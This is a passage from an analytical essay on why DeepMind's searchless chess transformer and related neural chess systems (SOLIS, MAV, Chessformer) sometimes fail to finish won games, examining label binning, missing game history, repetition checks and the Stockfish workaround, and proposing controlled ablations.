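The February version labelled each move with a single bin. The October version uses HL-Gauss, which spreads the label over neighbouring bins. It centres a bell curve on the exact win percentage and gives each bin a share equal to the area under the curve across that bin. Two values in the same bin then have different labels, because the adjacent bin gets a larger share when the value is nearer the edge.

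The width of the curve matters here. Ruoss and colleagues give it as 0.75 divided by the number of bins, which is 0.006 for 128 bins, or about 0.6 percentage points, but they print the result as approximately 0.05. With the smaller width, and with the part of the curve above 100% cut off and the rest scaled up to compensate, the labels come out as follows:

| Stockfish's report | Win percentage | Share in the top bin | Share in the next bin |
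|---|---|---|---|
| +15 pawns | 99.60% | 65.9% | 31.0% |
| +20 pawns | 99.94% | 79.7% | 19.3% |
| +30 pawns | 99.998% | 81.7% | 17.5% |
| Mate in five | 100% | 81.8% | 17.5% |
| Mate in three | 100% | 81.8% | 17.5% |

Smoothing therefore favours larger leads, and favours a mate that Stockfish has found over a 15-pawn lead, but only weakly. A network that had learned these labels exactly would score the mates at 99.46% and the 15-pawn lead at 99.32%, and a small prediction error could reverse that order. The two mates still have identical labels because the curve has the same centre for both.

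If the width were 0.05, or five percentage points, even a perfectly learned mate would score only about 96%. No move could then pass the team's 99% test for overwhelming wins, so the smaller figure is probably right. The Lichess ratings did not change between the versions, which suggests that the rated games came from the February networks, which were trained without smoothing.

### The mate in three and the mate in five

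In the game where the program passed over a mate in three, the smallest network played White against a human with a Lichess blitz rating of 2145. The mate in three began with a knight check on h6, but White chose a mate in five that began with a knight check on d6. Ruoss and colleagues show the position only as a diagram and don't say how the game ended.

The network's scores for the two checks were probably not exactly equal, but the difference would reflect its estimate of the winning chances after each one. Those estimates need not depend on how quickly the check leads to mate. A slow mate in a familiar type of position could easily score higher than a quick one in an unusual position.

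After the knight check and Black's reply, White had a mate in four. If White continued correctly, the detour would add only two moves. But on the next turn the network scored all the moves again from a new FEN, and a different winning plan could score slightly higher. If that plan also took five moves, White would be no nearer to mate than before. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the program might "randomly alternate between different strategies" in this way.

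"Randomly" may be meant loosely. According to the methods section, the program chooses at random only for the first five moves of a game, to create variety, and then always plays the highest-scoring move. But the caption to the example mentions "a bad softmax sample" as a possible cause of a later mistake. Softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities for a random choice. If the program chose this way throughout the game, it would alternate constantly. At the published setting, moves scored at 99.6%, 99.5% and 98.0% would have probabilities of about 54%, 44% and 2%.

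Without random choices, the program always gives the same answer to the same input. But when an arrangement of pieces recurs in a game, the input differs, because the FEN also contains the move number and the fifty-move counter. When moves have nearly equal scores, a change in these digits may change the move the program chooses. This can break a loop or start one, but it brings White closer to mate only by luck.

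In theory, the counter could be more useful than that, because a network that had learned how Stockfish's evaluations drop near the fifty-move limit would hurry at the last moment, as Leela did in its 192-move game. But human players rarely make forty aimless moves in a won position, so the training games presumably contained few examples, and the paper doesn't examine this.

### Blindness to repetition

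The network is also handicapped because its input includes the fifty-move counter but no earlier positions. A move can allow a draw claim by repetition in one game but not in another with the same FEN, and the network must give it the same score in both.

Stockfish also calculated the labels without the game history, so no label could reflect a repetition of an earlier position. Ruoss and colleagues had collected individual positions from the games and removed duplicates before training. For the model to learn to account for repetitions, they would have had to add previous positions to its input and also give Stockfish the history when it scored each position.

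In the February version, DeepMind's team calls this blindness to repetition and the indecisiveness "minor technical issues" and claims they can be solved only with some access to the game history. Detecting repetition in general does require a record of earlier positions, but solving indecisiveness doesn't, because a fixed table of moves can convert every won position. The team's own remedy for indecisiveness also uses no game history.

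### The check for repetition

To reduce draws, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule outside the network. Before choosing a move, the program checks whether any of its moves would produce a position for the third time. If so, it replaces the network's score for that move with 50%, the value of a draw. The program then avoids the move when it is winning, because its alternatives score near 100%, and chooses it when it is losing, because a draw is better than any alternative.

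The check covers only positions that the program itself creates, but the opponent can also complete a repetition. In the earlier loop from the rook ending, Black's king move produces the starting position for the third time. Until then, none of White's moves has produced any position more than twice, so the check never triggers and Black claims the draw.

To prevent this, the program would have to look one ply further and reject moves that let the opponent complete a repetition. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their bots "cannot plan ahead" to avoid being forced into a repetition. Even a perfect check for repetitions would leave the other winning moves tied.

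### Letting Stockfish choose

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish during the game to address the network's indecisiveness, which comes from having no preference for faster wins. If the network scores its top five moves all above 99%, the program checks them with Stockfish. If Stockfish also scores all five above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

On the win-percentage scale, 99% corresponds to a lead of about 12.5 pawns. Many won endgames score lower than that until Stockfish's search reaches the mate. An eight-pawn lead, for example, is only 95%, so the program would get no help even if it had been shuffling for thirty moves.

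The five-move requirement also excludes other positions. Stockfish isn't used if White is in check and has only three legal moves, even if all three force mate, or if only two moves win. The network then has to find a winning move by itself, and it has no information about which one wins faster.

Stockfish also can't choose a move outside the network's top five. When nineteen moves win, as in the rook ending, the top five may not include the best one. Suppose only four of the nineteen bring mate closer and the network's top five are effectively a random selection from the nineteen. They would include at least one of the four about 74% of the time. On the remaining turns, Stockfish could only pick the move that delays mate least. A real network's ranking is probably better than random, and choosing the best of five should usually be enough to make progress, but progress isn't guaranteed.

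The procedure has a stranger gap when Stockfish disagrees with the network. Suppose the network gives five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, but its top-ranked move is stalemate. Stockfish would evaluate that move as a draw, so the condition for using Stockfish's choice would fail. As Ruoss and colleagues describe the procedure, the program would then play the stalemating move, because Stockfish's evaluation only determines whether its choice is used and doesn't rule out bad moves.

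In the mate-in-three example, the program didn't play the quickest win, so this procedure either wasn't running or couldn't help. Fewer than five moves may have scored above 99%, or the knight move to h6 may have been outside the top five. The paper gives no scores for that position.

### Different ratings against humans and bots

On Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 when it accepted challenges only from humans, and 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues gave these results in February:

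| Player | Rating against bots | Games | Rating against humans | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2054 | 553 | – | – |
| 136 million parameters | 2156 | 169 | – | – |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 228 | 2895 | 174 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2713 | 30 | – | – |

(Fewer than 4.5% of the games in the bots column were against humans.)

DeepMind suggests three reasons for the 596-point difference between the network's ratings against humans and against bots. Humans tend to resign when the network has an overwhelming advantage, while many bots play on, so the network has to finish more of its won games against bots and has more chances to fail. Humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may be on different scales. Finally, the network sometimes makes tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans do.

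The seven games in the appendix are consistent with the point about resignation. The network won five, drew one and lost one. All five wins end before checkmate, the quickest on move 19, and the only game that reaches mate is the one the network lost. Even a player that did not know how to checkmate could have won the same five games, provided its opponents resigned when these did.

Still, failed conversions can't plausibly account for most of the difference. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 should score about 97% against opponents rated 2299. For drawn wins alone to reduce that score to 50%, the player would have to reach a won position and then draw in about 94% of all its games. A more believable rate, such as one game in ten, would lower the network's rating by only about 35 points if it would otherwise have scored 55%.

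Ruoss and colleagues write that a single tactical blunder explains most of the network's losses to bots, which also suggests that shuffling wasn't the main cause of those losses. Shuffling could still have caused draws, but they don't say how many games the network drew or how those draws came about.

In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) was unsure what the network's rating of 2895 against humans meant. He thought its opponents in the published games looked fairly weak and guessed that the rating might correspond to about 2500 in over-the-board chess. He considered the network similar in strength to Leela restricted to a single position per move, a version he had beaten with a score of 78% in a 101-game match. Leela had improved since then, and he expected a new match to be much closer.

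### How often does it fail?

Neither version of the paper reports how many won positions the network converts, and neither compares its results with and without the workarounds. Google DeepMind's *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), the page that accompanies the released code, lists programs for training a network, solving puzzles and playing tournaments, but no test that plays won positions to the end. It is therefore unknown how often the network shuffles, how often it misses a win as a result and how many of those wins the workarounds save.

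The network's high overall puzzle score gives a little indirect evidence that it often finds the quickest mate when a puzzle asks for one. Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network's moves exactly match the published solution, so a mate in five would count as a failure in a mate-in-three puzzle. But the results are grouped by difficulty and don't separate mating puzzles from others. Puzzles also tend to have a single good solution, while shuffling is most likely when almost every move wins.

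The one draw in the appendix shows a related indifference. After 129 moves the network, playing Black, reached an ending with a rook against a bishop, which is usually a draw, though only the side with the rook has realistic winning chances. Four moves later it gave the rook away with a check, leaving White with a king and bishop, which can't force mate. If the network scored all its moves at about 50%, it rated giving up the rook about as highly as keeping it. Black probably had no forced win, so this wasn't a failed conversion, but a human would have made the opponent defend for a while.

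Anyone with suitable hardware could now look for failed conversions, because Google DeepMind has released all three networks and its tournament program saves complete games. A tester could pick out the games in which the network drew from a won position, then repeat the tournament with the workarounds switched on or off.

### The argument over "without search"

The February paper attracted a lot of attention for claiming grandmaster-level play without search. Yoav Goldberg (2024) objected that the workaround for indecisiveness "introduces search to the player strategy", contradicting the main claim. He also saw the workaround as chess knowledge added by hand, since the programmers had to recognise the problem and write a special rule for it.

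Goldberg gives the example of two rooks against a bare king, which even beginners learn to win. Nearly every move keeps the win, and the rooks have plenty of room to move around without making progress. Training only on winning chances does nothing to discourage this. No grandmaster would play this way, so he thinks a network trained on these labels cannot truly play at grandmaster level, however well it learns.

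This describes the labels correctly. Goldberg's stronger claim, that the network "has no way of avoiding" aimless play, goes too far, because its imperfect scores may happen to be higher for positions close to mate. The example also doesn't describe the program that played on Lichess. With two rooks against a king, at least five moves would normally score above 99%, so Stockfish would take over and mate.

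Goldberg adds that the repetition rule would be hard to learn from human games even with the full history. Good players know the rule and avoid repeating positions when they are winning, so their games would contain few examples of a winning player drawing by repetition. This is a reasonable point about learning from human games, but it applies less to DeepMind's method, in which the network learns from Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish applies the rule and could have labelled a repeating move as a draw if the team had given it the earlier positions.

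He also points out, correctly, that the training labels contain the results of an enormous amount of search. He estimates that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, the time it spent on each of the 15.3 billion labels. He mistakenly describes the result as the share of winning positions among those examined. Stockfish finds the best line by minimax, and the team converted its score with a formula.

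Ruoss and colleagues don't dispute that. They say they wanted to find out whether a network could reproduce the results of Stockfish's search without itself searching. They don't claim that the state-value network plays without search, because it evaluates the position after each legal move, and they accept that this might count as a one-step search. They also accept that a transformer might do something like a search internally, from one layer to the next.

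DeepMind's researchers are less careful about the workaround. They acknowledge in their discussion that the program needs "small domain-specific heuristics" to overcome its lack of history, but the February abstract claims success "without any domain-specific tweaks or explicit search algorithms". That fairly describes the network, and presumably the puzzle tests, but not a program that consults Stockfish during its games.

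Stockfish takes over only after the network has five moves that it scores above 99%, so the network must already have outplayed its opponent. Against humans who resign at that point, Stockfish's help may have had almost no effect on the rating. Against bots that play on, it may have saved many wins. Goldberg's criticism doesn't refute the claim that the network evaluates positions extremely well, but nobody has shown that the network can win complete games at the same level without Stockfish.

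*Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took a milder view of the workarounds. Its author didn't think the flaws were very serious, because the moves leading to a position seldom affect what should be played next, and a player can reach grandmaster strength without knowing about repetition if opponents don't exploit this.

In the post's example, king and rook against king, the aimless play comes mainly from the earlier decision to label every mate as 100%. The post instead attributes the aimless play to the bins, which do hide differences between large leads.

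Arjun mainly doubted the rating, because only people who choose to challenge a bot play against it, and they may be quite unlike ordinary players on the site. The paper's team replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against humans of all levels. Arjun then revised the post and accepted that the network was as good as described.

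These results are good evidence of playing strength, though the team had not published the games. They don't settle whether the transformer reliably finishes won games, because a player that fails to do so usually draws, and the reply gives losses but not draws. It also omits how many of the games Stockfish finished.

Leela Chess Zero's developers made a different objection in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). They reported that their latest network, BT4, solved more puzzles using its policy than DeepMind's best network did using its predicted values. They added that playing by value typically gains about 150 Elo points over playing by policy on such puzzles, so the comparison put BT4 at a disadvantage. The result challenges DeepMind's claim to have the strongest searchless engine, but it provides little evidence about finishing won games, since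 puzzles end once the solver has found the key moves.

### The October version

The revised paper answers some of these criticisms. In its abstract, which Google DeepMind reproduces with the code, the team no longer claims to do without domain-specific tweaks, only that the network performs "no explicit search". The title no longer mentions grandmasters. The paper emphasizes ChessBench, the team's name for its published positions and labels, and measuring how closely a network can imitate Stockfish. In February, the team wrote that a large enough network might eventually close the gap, but the new abstract describes perfect imitation as "still beyond reach".

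The team also added Leela to the comparison, both with and without search, as a commenter on LessWrong had asked. A new test used Fischer random chess, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The smallest network's rating against bots fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Fischer random. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the positions were too different from the training data.

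That result may also be relevant to endgames. Long stretches of shuffling can lead to positions that seldom occur in human games, where the network's scores are probably less reliable. Shuffling could then make a mistake more likely on each move, in addition to increasing the number of moves. The revision doesn't test this. It keeps both workarounds and still labels every mate as 100%.

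## Comparison with other neural chess systems

We can't tell from the failures of DeepMind's transformer whether its labels, its lack of game history or its lack of search caused them. Other systems address one or more of these possible causes.

### SOLIS and its scoring

SOLIS, a chess program from Baylor University, adds a search. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained it on 5 million positions from DeepMind's ChessBench dataset, as described in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*. The network converts each position, written in FEN notation, into a point in a high-dimensional space. During training, it learns to place positions with similar win percentages close together and others far apart.

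The researchers then averaged the points of positions that are 100% for White, averaged those of positions that are 0%, and drew an arrow from the second average to the first. A position's score is how far it lies along this arrow. SOLIS scores the position after each legal move, keeps the best three, and does the same for the replies. It usually continues for three to five plies, then works backwards by minimax. At five plies its tree has at most 364 positions.

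SOLIS also counts every forced mate as 100%, and it distinguishes between large advantages even less than DeepMind's bins do. Training treats two positions as similar if their win percentages differ by less than five points, so it pulls positions with a lead of more than about eight pawns towards the forced mates. The average for White's wins also combines mates in one with mates in twenty. The arrow therefore points towards winning in general, and a position closer to mate is not necessarily further along it.

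### Two drawn games

Hamara and colleagues report both repetition blindness and indecisiveness, and illustrate each with a drawn game. In Game C, SOLIS played Black with a five-ply search against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. SOLIS reached an endgame that the researchers call winning but drew by threefold repetition, which they attribute to the missing game history.

In Game I, their example of indecisiveness, SOLIS played White and both sides searched three plies. By move 50 Black had only a king and two pawns. White had a rook, a knight and three pawns, one of them on c7, a single step from promotion. On each of its remaining 38 moves, SOLIS could have made a queen that Black couldn't capture, but it never did. It gave away the knight on move 53 and lost a pawn four moves later. It also let a black pawn reach e2, where White's king could have taken it at any time from move 77.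 This was the position after White's 78th move:

`8/2P2k2/8/2R5/p7/P7/4p3/4K3 b - - 5 78`

White kept moving the rook and king back and forth, and the position returned after moves 81, 83, 85 and 87. Its fifth appearance made the game an automatic draw. Promoting the pawn or capturing on e2 would have made the repetition impossible.

So the game meant to show indecisiveness also ended by repetition. Because White's own moves completed each repetition, the check DeepMind added to its program would have rejected White's 83rd move, which produced the position for the third time. SOLIS would have had to play a different move, but it might have been just another rook move.

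Promotion takes one ply, so too little search can't explain the missing queen. SOLIS probably gave similar scores to positions with a queen and positions with a pawn on c7. If so, promotion may not have been among the three moves that SOLIS examined, or SOLIS may have kept postponing it. A three-ply search includes two moves by White, so moving the rook first and promoting next can score as well as promoting at once. The same choice comes up on the following turn, and White can put off promotion indefinitely.

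Searching a few more plies wouldn't necessarily help. A five-ply search is enough to reach a mate in three, but Hamara and colleagues acknowledge that SOLIS can't distinguish a mate in one from a mate in twenty. Their two games are weak evidence about much deeper searches, but they show that a program trained on DeepMind's labels can use some search and still shuffle pieces without making progress.

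SOLIS does finish some games. Four of the wins in the appendices end in checkmate. In Game A, it promoted two pawns on consecutive moves and mated six moves later. These games were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often SOLIS fails.

Draws appear to have been common in the matches. The paper labels each result as wins, losses and draws, but the points add up only if the middle number is the draws. If so, the larger SOLIS network drew about 42% of its games in 20 two-ply matches, of 100 games each, against Stockfish limited to ratings between 1500 and 2100. It is unknown how many of these draws came from won positions.

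### A model trained to name Stockfish's move

The training data for Google DeepMind's next chess transformer, the multi-action-value model (MAV), includes a remedy for this failure. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and also plays Connect Four and Hex. Given a chess position as text, MAV writes a list of legal moves with a win percentage for each.

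The researchers calculated the percentages from Stockfish 16's evaluations with the same formula as before and divided them into 64 bins. All forced mates therefore share the top bin with any lead above about 11 pawns. Schultz and colleagues recognise that this can make the model play aimlessly when it is winning, so they added a command that makes it also output the move Stockfish chose.

Because Stockfish ranks shorter mates higher, this extra target contains some information about the distance to mate, unlike the best-move labels in ChessBench. MAV learns to break ties as Stockfish would, whereas the 2024 program had to use Stockfish to break them during the game.

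The researchers say that the extra target lets MAV finish its games, but they give no conversion rate with or without it. MAV's rating of 2923 in their tournament, about the same as the 2926 of DeepMind's earlier network, offers some indirect support, because it would be difficult for a player that regularly drew won positions to reach that rating.

The team fine-tuned another version of MAV to write out a small minimax search before choosing its move, but the search examples didn't teach it the remedy, which is to predict the quickest win. According to a footnote, this version sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions, so the team stopped its games once either side was 12 pawns ahead. Its rating rose with more search, but because those games were stopped early, the rating doesn't measure whether it could finish them.

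This comes close to a test of labels against search, and it suggests the labels matter more. But the fine-tuning also changed the answer format and the training data mix, and the team didn't count either version's failures.

In a third version, MAV guides an ordinary MCTS with up to 2,000 simulations. As the paper describes it, this search relies on the action-values and plays the most visited move, so it doesn't use the output that gives Stockfish's move. This version reached a rating of 3209, and Schultz and colleagues don't mention any aimless play. Perhaps that much search was enough to prevent it, or perhaps nobody looked for it.

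### Networks with and without earlier positions

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024), two developers of Leela's networks, present a searchless player that does receive the game history. They trained its design, called Chessformer, on Leela's self-play games, using 500 million for the largest network. The input contains the current position and the previous seven, marks any repetitions, and includes a counter similar to the one for the fifty-move rule.

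Chessformer learned to predict the result of the game, the moves Leela's search favoured and the search's value estimates. None of its value targets measures how long a win will take. The developers don't list the number of moves left among the targets, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a game-length output in T82, another Leela transformer.

Monroe and Chalmers rated Chessformer 86 points above DeepMind's largest network when Chessformer played the move with the best value, and 48 points above when it followed its policy. They report neither failed conversions nor a test for them. Their games against DeepMind's network would be a good place to look for failed conversions, because only one of the two networks received the game history.

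By contrast, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer that uses neither game history nor search. They call Stockfish 17 their oracle, but the training labels were best moves from ChessBench that Stockfish 16 had generated.

Mészáros and colleagues write that opponents can easily draw against their network by threefold repetition. On Lichess, the network drew 41% of 100 bullet games and 35% of 55 slower blitz games. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it drew only 5% of 500 games. The researchers attribute the difference to Stockfish's ability to detect repetitions.

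Stockfish would avoid a repetition when it was winning, which explains why few of those games were drawn. When it was losing, a draw by repetition would have been a better result. The transformer won about 58% of the tournament games, so Stockfish was often losing, yet it seldom drew. If the transformer regularly repeated positions when it was winning, there should have been more draws, unless the weakened Stockfish often failed to take the repetition.

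Many of the Lichess draws may therefore have come from equal positions, or from positions the transformer was losing. About 86% of the bullet games were against bots, some of which may have been equally unable to detect repetition. The paper doesn't report which side was better in the drawn games.

The weakened versions of Stockfish drew only 1% to 3% of their games in this tournament. SOLIS's 42% looks high by comparison, though its opponents and playing conditions were different.

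*ChessArena* (2025), a platform on which language models play chess, directly tested the effect of giving models the earlier moves of a game. Adding these moves changed the scores by only 1% to 5%. The platform provides them mainly so that models can avoid draws by fivefold repetition, but the test didn't measure how often the models converted won positions.

### Systems from 2026

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small AlphaZero-style engine with search, a record of recent moves, and inputs for repetition and the fifty-move counter. Its network also learns to predict how long the game will last. Unlike Leela, the engine discards this output after training, so learning to predict game length can affect play only through its effect on the rest of the network.

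To encourage earlier wins, Braun discounted the values in the engine's search and softened the training results for positions far from the end of the game, but describes the benefit of discounting as unresolved. The engine's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, but this measures the effect of search on overall strength and can't show how much of the gain came from finishing won games.

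A newer version of Chessformer also receives seven earlier positions. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. They also used it for Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves without search. Their study of board history measures how well Maia-3 predicts those moves, not whether a network can finish a won game.

No searchless engine published in 2026 appears to have a distance-to-mate target. No one seems to have measured how often an engine converts won games before and after adding such a target or the game history.

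### What the systems have in common

The table compares the systems on the points that matter for conversion. "Unreported" means that a system's developers published no failures, so the system may still convert poorly.

| System | How training treats mates | Earlier positions supplied | Search during play | Failed conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer (2024) | All 100% | None | None, except Stockfish in some won positions | Reported, no rate |
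| SOLIS | All 100% | None | Usually 3 to 5 plies | Two games reported |
| MAV | All 100%, plus Stockfish's chosen move | At most one | None | Unreported |
| MAV with written-out search | All 100%, no quickest-win target in the search examples | At most one | Small minimax search | Aimless play reported, no rate |
| MAV with MCTS | As for MAV, but the chosen move is unused | At most one | 100 to 2,000 simulations | Unreported |
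| Chessformer (2024) | Game results and search values, no distance | Seven | None | Unreported |
| Transformer by Mészáros's team | Best move only, with mates tied | None | None | Repetition draws reported, but not whether it was winning |
| Braun's engine | Results discounted by distance, plus game length | Recent moves and repetitions | MCTS | Unreported |

All the systems with reported failures lack both a target that favours the quickest win and a proper game history, so the table alone can't show whether the labels or the missing history caused the failures. Missing history is unlikely to explain every case, because Leela still shuffled in its early games even though it received the recent positions.

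The systems differ in many other ways. SOLIS was trained on 5 million positions, and MAV on more than 4 billion from standard and Fischer random chess. Chessformer was trained on games an engine played against itself, where long endings are common, while ChessBench's positions come mostly from human games, where players often resign.

Mészáros and colleagues also removed positions from the training data if they had more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens. Winning players often reach such positions by promoting pawns. In a test on 1,000 of them, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions. If this network fails to finish won games, the missing examples could be responsible, even if the labels and the lack of history are not.

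Papers also differ in how much they discuss weaknesses. Hamara and colleagues devote part of their paper to their program's limitations, whereas Monroe and Chalmers concentrate on playing strength and network design. The number of systems with reported failures therefore depends partly on how much researchers write about weaknesses.

### Changing one thing at a time

A better comparison would start with one system, change a single part and play the same won positions to the end against the same defender. Several of these systems make that fairly easy:

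- **Labels:** Researchers could train DeepMind's network twice on the same positions, with every mate at 100% in one version and higher values for shorter mates in the other. They would need to reserve several of its 128 bins for mates, or the distances would disappear again. With MAV, they could simply leave out the command to name Stockfish's move, which requires no new training.
- **History:** They could train Chessformer with seven earlier positions and with none, on the same games and targets, and count each version's draws by repetition and under the fifty-move rule.
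- **Search:** SOLIS already has settings for depth and width, so the same network could play the same positions with a range of search sizes. The test should include mates both inside and outside the search's reach.
- **Choice of move:** Without retraining SOLIS, its developers could make its search give quicker mates higher scores, as Stockfish does. This would show whether the search was finding mates and then passing them over.

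One change may have no effect until another is made. For example, a preference for shorter mates can't help SOLIS if its search never reaches one. Testing every combination of old or new labels, with or without history, and with or without search would require eight versions of the program.
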